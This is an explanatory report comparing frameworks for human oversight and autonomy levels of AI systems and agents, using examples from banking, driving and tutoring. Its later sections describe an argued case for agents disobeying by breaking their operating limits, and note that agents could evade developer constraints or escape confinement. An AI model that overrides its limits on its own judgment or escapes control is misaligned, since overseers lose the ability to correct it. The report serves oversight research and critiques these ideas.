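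| Most autonomous level offered | All vendors (143) | Finance specialists (60) | Other vendors (83) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human support | 30 (21%) | 11 (18%) | 19 (23%) |
| Human-in-the-loop | 41 (29%) | 13 (22%) | 28 (34%) |
| Human-on-the-loop | 37 (26%) | 19 (32%) | 18 (22%) |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | 35 (24%) | 17 (28%) | 18 (22%) |

Half the vendors thus sold something that can act without prior approval. The two most autonomous levels account for 60 per cent of the finance specialists and, by the Centre's figures, 44 per cent of "general-purpose" vendors. (The second figure is really 36 of 83, or 43 per cent. The Centre seems to have added two rounded percentages.)

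"General-purpose" is also a misleading name for the second group. Elsewhere in its report, the Centre counts only 27 vendors with purely general-purpose products, along with 51 that sold both general and finance-specific products and eight that chose "other". Subtracting the 60 specialists from the 143 vendors leaves exactly the 83 in the second group, so the Centre appears to have compared specialists with everyone else.

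The Centre suggests that specialists can offer more autonomy because they build financial rules and risk limits into their products, making them trustworthy enough for repetitive jobs such as monitoring transactions. This is plausible, but the Centre's breakdown by task only partly supports it. About 12 of the 60 specialists offered event detection, such as spotting fraud, with a human on the loop, and only about five offered it with full autonomy. More specialists, about 11, offered full autonomy in products that reason with structured knowledge.

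The gap between the groups may not be real either. Even if the vendors were a random sample, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would range from almost zero to 33 percentage points. The difference in full autonomy alone, 28 per cent versus 22 per cent, could easily be due to chance. The sample also wasn't random, because the Centre recruited volunteers through partner organisations, professional networks and LinkedIn. It acknowledges that companies more engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond.

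The vendors also described themselves, and nobody checked their answers. A vendor may want to look advanced to investors or cautious to regulators, and it is hard to know which motive was stronger. The survey's short descriptions were also ambiguous. The Centre described "human-in-the-loop" as "AI acts, human approves", which could include a clerk who approves refusals after the system has sent them. The OECD's wording rules this out because the system acts only if the human agrees.

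Most importantly, customers may not use the highest level a vendor offers. By this method, the maker of the Aegis missile system would count as on the loop even if every ship kept Auto-Special switched off. Similarly, a bank can buy software with a fully autonomous mode and still require a person to sign every refusal. The figures also count vendors rather than customers or decisions, so a start-up with two clients carries as much weight as a supplier to hundreds of banks. More than half the vendors had 50 or fewer employees.

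The survey was taken only once, so it can't show an increase, as the Centre recognises in its section on limitations. The Centre nevertheless writes of "increasing autonomy" and compares its results with data from Anthropic, an AI company, which found that the share of tasks people delegated to its Claude models with little back-and-forth rose from 27 to 39 per cent in eight months. Anthropic's figure describes a change in how people use a chatbot, which is little evidence of how a bank configures its fraud detector. The survey is good evidence that products at all four levels are on sale to financial firms, but a regulator can't use it to work out how many loan refusals go out without a person seeing them.

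### How incident records code autonomy

Incident records come closer to actual use, because their coders ask what a system was doing when something went wrong. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Aiken did her study, developed one scheme for the AI Incident Database. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* sets out three levels:

- *Level 1*: the system operates independently, with no simultaneous human oversight.
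- *Level 2*: the system makes decisions or acts while a human actively observes it and can override it in real time.
- *Level 3*: the system suggests decisions or actions to a human, who actively chooses to go ahead.

CSET numbers its levels in the opposite direction to SAE and ISO/IEC 22989, with level 1 the *most* autonomous, so anyone merging its data with another source has to reverse the numbers first. CSET's level 3 also combines the OECD's human support and human-in-the-loop levels, so a researcher can convert OECD levels into CSET levels but needs the original reports to convert CSET levels into OECD ones.

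CSET's coders record how autonomously the technology operated "at the time of the incident", which avoids the main weakness of the Cambridge survey. If a sailor had switched Aegis from Auto-Special to Semi-Auto a minute before an accident, the coder should choose level 3. SAE's levels instead depend on what the manufacturer designed a feature to do.

Real events can also be hard to code. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if needed, but US investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. The case is level 2 if the coder goes by the operator's job, but level 1 if the coder takes "actively observes" literally. This choice affects any study of whether supervision prevents accidents, because the literal reading puts failures of supervision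 in the class for unsupervised systems.

It can also be unclear which human the levels refer to. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, and he bought tickets on that basis. No employee was watching the conversation, which suggests level 1. But the chatbot only gave advice, and Moffatt chose to act on it, which suggests level 3. Level 1 fits better if the scale is about oversight, because Moffatt was a customer with no way to check the airline's system, but the definition of level 3 doesn't explicitly exclude him.

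If a clerk reviews last month's refusals, that oversight isn't simultaneous, so the bank's system would be at level 1, the same level as systems that nobody ever checks. The draft European standard on human oversight, by contrast, has a separate class for retrospective review.

The records also include few incidents from some industries. The published charts show 82 in information and communication but only seven in finance and insurance, too few to compare autonomy levels in that sector. Four of the seven met CSET's definition of AI harm, which requires that someone or something suffered harm directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. Even a large number of level 1 incidents would not prove that level 1 systems are more dangerous, because there may be more of them in use. The Cambridge survey can't show how many are in use, since it counts vendors rather than systems.

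The OECD wants countries to record AI incidents in a compatible way. In 2022 it planned to build an incident framework on its classification, and in 2025 it published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, including the system's autonomy. If national authorities use the four levels from 2022, they will be able to distinguish a clerk who interprets a score from one who approves a refusal, which CSET's scheme cannot do. But they will also face uncertainty about which level applies, since the OECD rated a credit scorer as low autonomy in its report and medium in its slides. A company that reports its own incident may have a reason to choose the level that favours it, for example by reporting that a human was in the loop.

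### Whether coders agree

At CSET, two annotators classify each incident independently, colleagues review their work, and the team checks a random selection before publication. But no measured rate of agreement on the autonomy field appears to be public for either CSET's scheme or the OECD's reporting framework. Review can correct careless mistakes, but it can also hide disagreements caused by a vague definition, because the published record shows only the final classification.

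A simple percentage would not be enough. If most incidents are level 1, two coders will often agree even when they are guessing. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In an invented example, two coders each put 70 per cent of incidents on level 1 and 15 per cent on each of the other two levels, and they agree on 80 per cent of cases. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15², or 53.5 per cent. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.535) ÷ (1 − 0.535), or about 0.57, which many researchers would call moderate. The 80 per cent figure can therefore make the coding seem more reliable than it is, because it includes agreement expected by chance.

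The closest evidence comes from the OECD's survey and Aiken's experiment, in which people often disagreed about autonomy. Trained annotators with several news reports should do better than volunteers with a short description, but news reports often don't mention who was watching a system or what that person could have stopped, and training can't supply those facts. If CSET kept the two annotators' original answers, it could settle much of this without coding another incident.

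## Defining oversight by cause and effect

Baum and Laux, who published their taxonomy in March 2026 and later revised it, ask whether the system would still have produced its output if the person had done nothing. Deciding whether the person was "actively observing" the system would instead require a coder to judge that person's attention.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux define a person as *in the loop* if the system cannot produce its output without that person's contribution. They define a person as *on the loop* if the process runs by default and the person can affect its outputs only by intervening from outside to prevent, change or override them.

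These definitions separate levels 5 and 6 of the 1978 automation scale. If the bank's clerk goes home ill, the refusal letters pile up at level 5, where each refusal needs the clerk's approval, but they all go out at level 6, where the clerk has an hour to veto each one. Baum and Laux therefore treat the two arrangements as different in kind, not as neighbouring degrees of automation.

The question about cause also works when a screen is misleading. Some software might display an "Approve" button but send the letter after an hour even if the clerk ignores it. The clerk appears to be a gate but has only a switch, because the letter doesn't need approval to be sent.

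Baum and Laux define "in the loop" more broadly than the usual sense, in which someone must act before the output takes effect. They also count people who validate a system's inputs or calibrate it, if the system can't run without them. A bank clerk who must confirm an applicant's income before the system can calculate a score is in the loop by this definition, even if refusals then go out automatically. A customer who reads "human in the loop" in the bank's brochure would probably assume that someone had approved the refusal.

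The class also depends on which decision is being considered. In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car, the driver is in the loop for the destination, which the car cannot set or change alone, but on the loop for the driving itself, including any change of route.

### Before, during and after

Baum and Laux divide on-the-loop involvement by when it happens. A self-driving car could have all three kinds:

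- *Synchronous*: a person watches the system run and can intervene at once. The driver brakes because the car has not noticed a lorry.
- *Asynchronous*: a person reviews the system's operation at intervals, for example in logs or an audit. An engineer reads a week of logs, sees that the car brakes late at one junction, and corrects the software.
- *Anticipatory*: a person limits what the system may do before it runs, or between runs. A fleet manager bars the cars from a street beside a school.

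One action can have two timings. For example, the engineer's correction comes after last week's journeys but before next week's. Baum and Laux allow for this by placing the timings in a nested model that covers both the provider's and the deployer's operations.

If asynchronous review counts as on the loop, the same broad class includes people who can prevent a crash and people who can only read about it afterwards. That may not matter much for a loan refusal, which the bank can often reverse, but when the harm is irreversible, "on the loop" means little without saying when the oversight happens.

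### Complementary and hybrid judgment

Baum and Laux's second dimension concerns how people form their judgments. Judgment is *complementary* if the person could in principle have reached the same judgment by independent means, so that the system only adds information. It is *hybrid* if the person could not have formed that judgment without the system's way of representing the situation. This is independent of whether the person is a gate or has a switch, so there are four combinations:

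| | Complementary | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A judge weighs a score for the risk of reoffending against the law and the facts of the case, then decides on parole | A surgeon operates through a display that overlays scans and AI labels on the patient's tissue |
| On the loop | An operator watches dashboards and camera feeds from a fleet of warehouse robots and steps in when necessary | A clinician oversees an intensive-care warning system after long use has changed how the clinician recognises danger |

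The clinician is the least obvious case. The system raises alarms without the clinician, but the clinician can change the thresholds or override the priorities. However, years of working with the system's predictions have partly shaped how the clinician assesses patients, so if the system fails to detect one kind of deterioration, the clinician may have learned to overlook it too. Baum and Laux call this arrangement precarious, because an overseer needs judgment at least partly independent of the system.

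Hybrid judgment isn't always a defect, since the surgeon would know less without the display. It is also a matter of degree, and in practice it is hard to tell where independent judgment ends and hybrid judgment begins. Baum and Laux cite a 2019 paper in which Green and Chen showed that algorithmic risk scores can change people's decisions and sometimes make them worse or less fair. A judge who appears to weigh the score independently may therefore be less independent than the table suggests. A hospital could test its clinicians by asking them to assess some patients without the system and comparing their assessments with those of colleagues who had never used it. Baum and Laux leave the question of how to measure independence to future research.

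### Is legal oversight always on the loop?

Baum and Laux use their classes to argue that "human oversight" in law is always an on-the-loop role. They reason that overseeing a process means supervising it from outside and intervening when something goes wrong, whereas someone the process needs in order to run is part of it. They define an overseer as a person who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor a system and intervene where necessary to substantially reduce its risks. They set no threshold for "substantially" because there is no established measure of "safe enough".

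On this account, the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR suggests a gate, because the test is whether a person took part in the decision. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a working switch, meaning that a person must be able to intervene. A clerk who approves every refusal without reading it oversees nothing, even though each refusal needs the clerk's approval. A colleague who watches the refusal letters go out, with enough training and time to stop the bad ones, may protect applicants better, even though no letter needs that colleague's consent.

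The argument is weaker when the person who must approve each decision is careful. Suppose a clerk must sign every refusal, reads each file, knows where the scores tend to be wrong, and declines to sign one refusal in ten. She is prepared, monitors the system, and intervenes in a way that reduces risk, so she seems to meet every condition in Baum and Laux's definition of an overseer, even though her signature is part of the process. The requirement that an overseer stand outside the process comes from Baum and Laux's view of what the word "oversight" means, not from the definition itself.

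They can reply that she has two roles, since her signature makes her a gate and her readiness to reject a refusal makes her an overseer. This is coherent, but she performs both roles in a single act, and separating them does little except preserve the rule. The rule is also hard to reconcile with Article 14, which requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. That requirement is a gate, and the legislature put it in the article on human oversight. A weaker claim is consistent with these cases, namely that a mandatory signature is neither necessary nor sufficient for oversight. That is enough for a regulator to refuse to count the clerk who signs without reading as an overseer.

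Baum and Laux accept that one person may hold both roles. This causes little trouble for the driver of the self-driving car, because choosing a destination does not interfere with watching the road. It is harder for a clerk who has to clear the day's refusals and also notice when the scoring system is failing. Stopping the system would interrupt her own work and could reveal that she had signed bad refusals earlier. But doing the work also keeps her familiar with the system, which an outside supervisor might not be.

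Baum and Laux propose two remedies but concede that neither removes the conflict. The bank can have other people look for patterns across many decisions and check legal compliance, as in the layers that Gaube and colleagues describe. It can also design the software to show the clerk where her judgments differ from an independent benchmark, such as a second clerk's decision on the same file.

### Counting the questions a machine asks

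*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies the same arrangements using an idea from the theory of computation. An *oracle machine* is a program that can pause, ask an outside source (the oracle) a question and continue with the answer. Here the oracle is a person. If *T* is the program and *f* is the function that gives the person's answer to each question, the combined system is *T*ᶠ. The mathematics doesn't assume that the person is correct, or even consistent from one day to the next.

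A question counts as a *real query* only if the answer can affect which outputs are possible. The person can also reply with an emergency stop, which ends the program with no output, but this possibility alone does not make a query real. Chiodo and his co-authors then distinguish three arrangements:

- *Trivial monitoring*: the program makes no real queries, so the person can only let it finish or stop it. The program computes the same function whoever is watching.
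- *Endpoint action*: the program makes one real query, at the end, and the answer is the output. This corresponds to what computer scientists call a many-one reduction.
- *Involved interaction*: the program makes more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

For example, a route planner could offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or consult the driver throughout the planning on decisions such as when and where to travel and how many stops to make.

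These classes don't match the distinction between gates and switches. A clerk who must approve each refusal and a clerk who has an hour to veto it are both trivial monitors if all they can do is stop the letter. If the bank instead grants the loan whenever a clerk says no, there are two possible outputs, and the clerk's answer is a real query. To classify the clerk, an auditor would have to find out what happens after a "no", which is useful information that the loop terms leave out.

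Counting queries can also exaggerate the differences between systems. Answering a route planner's 20 yes-or-no questions could be mathematically equivalent to making one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) routes, even though the questions seem more interactive. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that a person can answer 20 questions but can't sensibly read a million options, so the formal class has to be considered together with human limits.

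Baum and Laux's main example of trivial monitoring is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision, misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds, and warned the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly human reaction time. The label doesn't quite fit, because the operator could steer the car as well as stop it. The operator had what Baum and Laux call a switch, but could have used it in time only if she was already watching the road.

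Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction to meet legal duties of oversight, because a person who answers questions along the way can see more of how the machine reaches its result. They also warn that a long exchange makes it harder to establish whose decision caused a bad outcome, and they call this trade-off between explainability and responsibility unavoidable. That is probably too strong, because an investigator with a complete log could sometimes rerun the program with one answer changed and see whether the outcome changes.

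Their advice conflicts with the independence that Baum and Laux want from an overseer. A large bank could do both by involving one clerk deeply in each decision and having another, uninvolved clerk watch. A small lender with a single clerk would have to choose between involvement and independence.

### Who oversees whom

Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *Preposition Salad*, complain that universities, governments and companies have not clearly defined how people are supposed to oversee AI systems or work with them. They also cover machines that oversee people, as the subtitle of their article in the journal *Systems Engineering* indicates: *Architecting Human-AI Systems for Effective Collaboration and Oversight* (2025) deals with the "Human/AI" in, on, over, under and along the loop. Singh (2026), in *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, a thesis at George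 Washington University, describes three relationships:

- *Oversight*: one party acts, and the other chooses when to intervene. The overseer can control the system directly or influence it indirectly, for example with warnings.
- *Delegation*: the main actor must hand over a task before the other party does anything.
- *Teaming*: both must act, with a division of work that is either fixed or changes as they go.

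The human can be either the overseer or the one being overseen. Automated emergency braking, which SAE's driving levels leave out, counts under this definition as a machine overseeing a driver. The next table applies the three schemes to the bank.

| Arrangement | Baum and Laux | Chiodo and colleagues | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk must approve each refusal | In the loop | Trivial monitoring, if "no" only stops the letter | Direct oversight, approval required |
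| A clerk has an hour to veto each refusal | On the loop | Trivial monitoring, if a veto only stops the letter | Direct oversight, passive |
| A clerk must choose one of three loan offers from the system | In the loop | Endpoint action | Direct oversight, selection required |
| A clerk asks the system for a score, then decides | In the loop | Endpoint action | Delegation to the AI |

In the first row, Singh treats mandatory approval as a form of oversight, while Baum and Laux hold that approval by itself is not oversight. Requiring only approval could therefore satisfy a contract that promises "human oversight" under Singh's scheme but breach it under Baum and Laux's.

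In Singh's process, designers first choose a level of analysis and allocate tasks and relationships. They then look for likely problems, such as too much trust in the AI, and check whether conditions where the AI is used, such as time pressure, will make those problems worse.

In *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*, Singh and Szajnfarber expand two broad concepts of human involvement into 11 architectures and test some of them in a simulated minefield. A ground vehicle leads troops along a route while a drone scans each stretch. The AI takes one minute to judge a scan and a human expert takes 30. Hitting a mine adds 40 minutes. In one mixed arrangement, an approver spends five minutes checking the AI's confidence and reassigns the analysis if the odds are 50/50 or worse.

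The AI alone took 75.6 minutes on average but hit a mine in about a fifth of runs. Humans and AI working together took 101.8 minutes and hit none. Humans alone also hit none, but one slide gives their average time as 212 minutes and another as 137, so working with the AI saved about 110 or 35 minutes, depending on which figure is correct. The simulated approver follows a fixed rule, so the result isn't evidence that a tired soldier would catch the AI's mistakes.

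### Component or overseer

The tension between gate and switch is as old as the term "human in the loop". *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces the term's earliest exact use in print to a 1958 report by the US Naval Research Laboratory. The idea came from missile fire-control engineers, who treated the operator as a component of the machine. In 1954, Birmingham and Taylor wrote that the operator's task should ideally be no more complex than a simple amplifier's, and they regarded monitoring the machine for safety as a separate job.

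Anderson and Fort argue that engineers try to remove the human component wherever they can, while ethicists try to strengthen the human overseer. They consider terms built on both aims unsuitable for ethics, and propose rating how much people participate in the community that produces a technology. Each person or group gets a score from 1 to 3 on *inclusion* (from replaceable to unique), *guidance* (from passively testing the system to designing it) and *persistence* (from a brief contribution to one that carries over into other projects).

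On their scale, a safety driver whose main power is to press a red button scores 1, 1 and 2 or 3. Remote drivers who advise the car in difficult situations score 2, 2 and 2 or 3, because the car acts on their suggestions. Algorithm developers can score 2, 3 and 3. The safety driver has the most immediate power to prevent a crash but scores lower than the developers, who may be absent when it happens. The scale therefore can't replace the causal classes, but a bank could use it to ask whether its clerks had any say in designing the system they oversee. Anderson and Fort consider the reflection behind a rating more important than the number.

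### Eight tutors and an AI assistant

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, co-authored by Baum, applied the causal classes to people doing real oversight work. The researchers followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI learning assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and each tutor had to comment on at least five anonymised conversations a week. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held workshops after six and twelve weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

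The tutors had enough freedom and could manage the workload, but they found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. They also felt cut off from the students, and one called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". In week nine the researchers added five features to the interface, which let tutors filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors, message students and receive replies to their own comments. The researchers also rewrote the assistant's instructions to reflect the tutors' comments, mainly to keep its explanations short and give away less in its hints.

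The tutors most valued the sharing page and the filter, which let them pick conversations worth reading. Seven of the eight then reported a greater sense of mastery, and the other reported no change. Ratings for connection with other people mostly stayed level or fell, even though the tutors praised the sharing page in discussion. The study had eight people, no comparison group and about three weeks of use, so these ratings aren't enough to establish what the new features achieved.

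Better design did not settle what counted as a mistake. One tutor noticed that they had objected to something in one conversation and to its opposite in another. The researchers concluded that an interface can display a standard or help people discuss it, but someone responsible for the assistant has to decide how it should behave. The tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant, but the researchers also saw a risk in this. Overseers who learn from a system may come to judge as it does, which would make their judgment hybrid.

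The researchers expect the difficulties to vary with timing. Synchronous overseers may lose focus because little happens, while asynchronous overseers see plenty but find it monotonous. Anticipatory work might be more varied, but the researchers know of no empirical studies of it.

The researchers classed the tutors as asynchronously on the loop, which is doubtful for most of the study. Baum and Laux's definition requires the power to prevent, change or override outputs. Until week nine, the tutors could describe a bad answer but could not correct it through the interface, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of their comments before letting them affect the assistant. The researchers acknowledge that the comments changed the assistant only once. For the first two months the tutors were closer to observers than overseers, and redesigning the screen alone could not have given them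 the power to intervene.

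## Autonomy levels for AI agents

An AI agent may take dozens of actions on a single instruction, whereas a clerk who signs a refusal letter deals with one decision. If the bank tells an agent to process this week's loan applications, the agent might open each file, email applicants for missing payslips, correct addresses in the customer database, send refusals and pay out loans. "Human in the loop" describes this agent only if the bank specifies which of these actions a person must approve.

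Approving every action an agent takes is rarely practical. If an agent takes 40 actions to process an application and a clerk spends 30 seconds checking each one, the checking takes 20 minutes, perhaps longer than processing the application by hand. Approving only the final result is quicker, but by then the agent has already sent emails and changed the database. Errors also accumulate, so an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, completes 50 steps without a mistake only about 60 per cent of the time.

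Researchers disagree about what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that OpenAI defines agents by their ability to accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasises that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. The paper also describes a study in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they didn't know how far it would go. Clear autonomy levels could help these users, provided the levels describe what the user has to do.

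### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has less agency and more autonomy than one that can browse the web and run programs but keeps asking for guidance.

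An example illustrates that autonomy is a design choice. The model, tools, computer and request stay the same, and only the user's role changes. In each case, the user asks how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

1. *Operator*: The user plans the work and the agent helps on demand. When the user opens a search engine, the agent suggests queries, and when the user starts to chart some data, it suggests code. It doesn't act unless the user calls on it or approves.
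2. *Collaborator*: The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. The user gives the agent the reports to read and keeps the data analysis. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells the user, who decides to skip it. The user can take over the agent's share of the work at any time.
3. *Consultant*: The agent plans and does most of the work, but asks the user which literature to explore further and whether its references are reliable. The user can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to edit its work directly or take over.
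4. *Approver*: The agent displays its plan without asking for comments. It contacts the user only when it is stuck, for example at a login screen, or needs consent for a consequential action. It also chooses a format for the report and asks the user to confirm it.
5. *Observer*: The agent finds the sources, downloads data, writes and runs the analysis and produces the report. The user can read its activity logs and press an emergency off switch, but has no other influence.

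"Human approval" could therefore mean level 1, where the user approves any action the agent suggests, or level 4, where the user approves only a few. Feng and colleagues place an agent with a human approver at their second-highest level of autonomy, while the OECD places a system that acts "if the human agrees" at its second-lowest. The rankings differ because the OECD's level describes one action, whereas Feng and colleagues rank the whole job, most of which the approver never sees.

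At level 5, a user who reads the logs as they appear and is ready to shut the agent off is still on the loop, though they can only intervene by stopping the agent entirely. If nobody reads the logs, the user is out of the loop in practice, but the agent is still at level 5 because the level depends on the controls the developer provides, not on whether anyone uses them.

Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, so the user can also be another AI agent. If a bank's main agent asks a second agent to verify an applicant's income, the main agent could be the second one's approver. The "level 4" label would then be accurate for the second agent even though no person had approved anything. The label therefore couldn't be used to show compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires oversight by natural persons.

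### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest autonomy level at which an agent can operate. The certifier could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit AI evaluator such as METR, or a company. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent stays at or below a particular level. The certifier would then run private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes.

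A certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. If the developer gave the agent a tool for changing databases, the certificate would be invalid until the certifier reviewed the agent again. Minor updates could get a faster review. Developers could also use certificates to predict how agents will work together. A group of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions that never came, and a group of level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it.

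The proposed test is less convincing. In an "assisted evaluation", the tester sets a pass mark and first lets the agent attempt the tasks alone. An agent that passes is level 5. Otherwise, the tester allows approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passes. This measures how much help the agent needs, although Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is separate from capability. A careless agent that never asks permission and often fails would not qualify as level 5, even though people can restrain it only by switching it off. A certifier could catch such an agent by also trying to intervene while it works.

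A certificate also wouldn't show how much risk an agent poses. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a level 4 agent that can do so once its user clicks "approve", and conclude that the risks are similar. The risks are even more similar if the user approves everything.

### Scales based on what the system can do

Other researchers start from the system instead of the user. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the driving levels into a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. They add three more scales: efficacy (how much the agent can affect its environment, and how consequential that environment is), goal complexity and generality. An agent's four ratings make up its "agentic profile":

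| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy, but AlphaGo can affect only a game, while Claude can operate a computer. A regulator who considered only autonomy would treat them alike. An agent's profile applies to a particular deployment, because new tools can raise the agent's efficacy without changing the underlying model.

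Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy ratings depend on whether an agent's environment is simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning that the agent affects the world only through people. If the bank's agent transfers money by itself, it fits none of these types, because the payment is real, involves no physical object and needs no human intermediary. Two assessors could therefore rate the same agent differently.

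One autonomy scale for AI agents mixes ability with supervision. At level 2, a system "can conduct a range of automated tasks", but a person must stay ready to take control. At level 5, it can do every task without oversight or control. An agent that could do every task alone, but whose owner insists on watching it, would be at level 5 for ability and a lower level for supervision.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) also adapts the driving levels. Its examples range from a factory arm that repeats fixed movements (level 0) to a digital agronomist that runs a farm without human oversight (level 5). The examples for the levels in between are a grammar checker that suggests corrections, a robotic vacuum cleaner, a surgical robot that sutures a wound but hands over to a surgeon if bleeding starts, and a warehouse robot that its supervisors can override.

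Mirsky argues that agents should sometimes disobey, as a guide dog does when its handler tells it to walk in front of a car. The agent would work out what the person wants and how they plan to get it, check the plan against standing goals such as the person's safety, and propose an alternative, ask a question or refuse. The form of disobedience depends on the agent's level. A level 2 agent may ignore an instruction, a level 3 agent may take control from the person, and a level 4 agent may break the limits on its operation. The warehouse robot, for example, might break through a fence to move explosives away from a fire.

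Refusing to cross a road usually leaves everyone safer while they sort out the disagreement. A robot breaking through a warehouse fence is harder to accept, because the warehouse's owner relied on the fence when deciding how closely to supervise the robot. If an agent decides when its limits apply, "full autonomy under constraints" gives an overseer little assurance about what it won't do.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much the AI model controls what a program does, which an engineer could check in the code. At the bottom, the model produces text and has no effect on what the program does next. At the next level, a "router" chooses between paths that a developer has written. Above that, the model chooses which function to run and with what inputs. A "multi-step agent" also decides whether to continue and what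 to do next. At the top, a "fully autonomous agent" writes new code and runs it.

This scale can give a very different rating from one based on the user's role. Suppose an agent writes a short program to chart some data and asks its user for permission to run it. Mitchell and colleagues' table of levels puts the agent at the top because it writes and runs new code, while Feng's scale could put it at level 1. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues describe the top level more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which might exclude this agent. The narrower definition makes more sense as the target of a ban, but an inspector would have to know what the constraints are and whether they hold.

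### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed agent products, industry surveys, news reports and research, and assessed how autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency. They conclude that greater autonomy increases some benefits, such as how much help an agent can give, but also increases the risks to people. Safety worries them most, partly because actions that are harmless one at a time can combine to cause harm. For instance, an agent may have good reason to read a customer's file and to send emails, but it can leak the file by reading it and then emailing its contents.

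Their objection to the top level in particular is that developers lose control of the code. At the four lower levels, developers decide what code an agent can use, so they can block a dangerous function or a connection to an outside party. An agent that writes its own code could create a security breach that the developers never thought of, or get around a limit meant to stop it. Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" that would justify this level of autonomy, and favour semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control.

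They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The incident is a good argument for a human check before an irreversible action, but a weaker one against agents that write code, because a system that cannot write code could also launch a missile by mistake.

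Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of a level 5 agent may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they describe two exceptions. The first is when a developer can show that human involvement makes the results worse, for instance because the information is too complex for people to follow. The second is when the agent works in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its actions can't affect anything outside. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's effects are wholly contained, it is robustly aligned (it reliably pursues what people intend) and its capabilities are significantly limited.

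The exception for closed environments is a reasonable argument against a blanket ban, since there is little reason to forbid an agent from rewriting its own code inside a simulated factory. But it only works if the agent stays confined, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that safety researchers worry that highly capable agents could escape. The exception for human error needs stronger evidence than a comparison of average results, because people might make an agent slightly worse on most days and still prevent a rare but serious failure.

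Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "fully autonomous". Feng's level 5 agent has an off switch, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's is subject to no oversight or control, and Mitchell's writes and runs its own code. A legislature that wanted to ban fully autonomous agents would have to choose a definition. Banning all agents that write and run code would cover many ordinary programming tools, while banning only agents with no off switch would leave most of the risks that Mitchell and colleagues describe in place. A ban on irreversible actions taken without approval outside a closed environment would fit their argument better than either.

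### Rating capability and permission separately

In *Separating Capability from Permission* (July 2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil proposed giving each agent two ratings. One covers what the agent can do, from C1 to C5, and the other covers what the company lets it do, from A1 to A5. The researchers compare an agent to an employee who is able to do a task but still needs a manager's approval.

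| Level | Capability (C) | Permitted autonomy (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns a result when someone calls it | Does a single task when someone calls it |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to advise | Recommends, and people carry out the action |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a defined task | Carries out several steps under supervision |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving each step |
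| 5 | Runs a whole operation, monitoring and adapting | Runs under policies that people set in advance |

Assessors first rate the agent's capability, which sets the highest permission level it can have. They then use the company's existing risk questionnaire to judge whether the risk at that level is acceptable, and lower the level until it is. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the company has to redesign the system or not use it.

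One of ExxonMobil's agents maintains sensor data from oil drilling. When an employee asks it to find and fix gaps in the data, a supervising program sends the request to one sub-agent that finds the gaps, another that reads logs to find the cause, and a third that starts a job to fill them. Each sub-agent is C3 on its own, but together they can plan and complete a series of tasks from a general goal, so the assessors rated the whole system C4.

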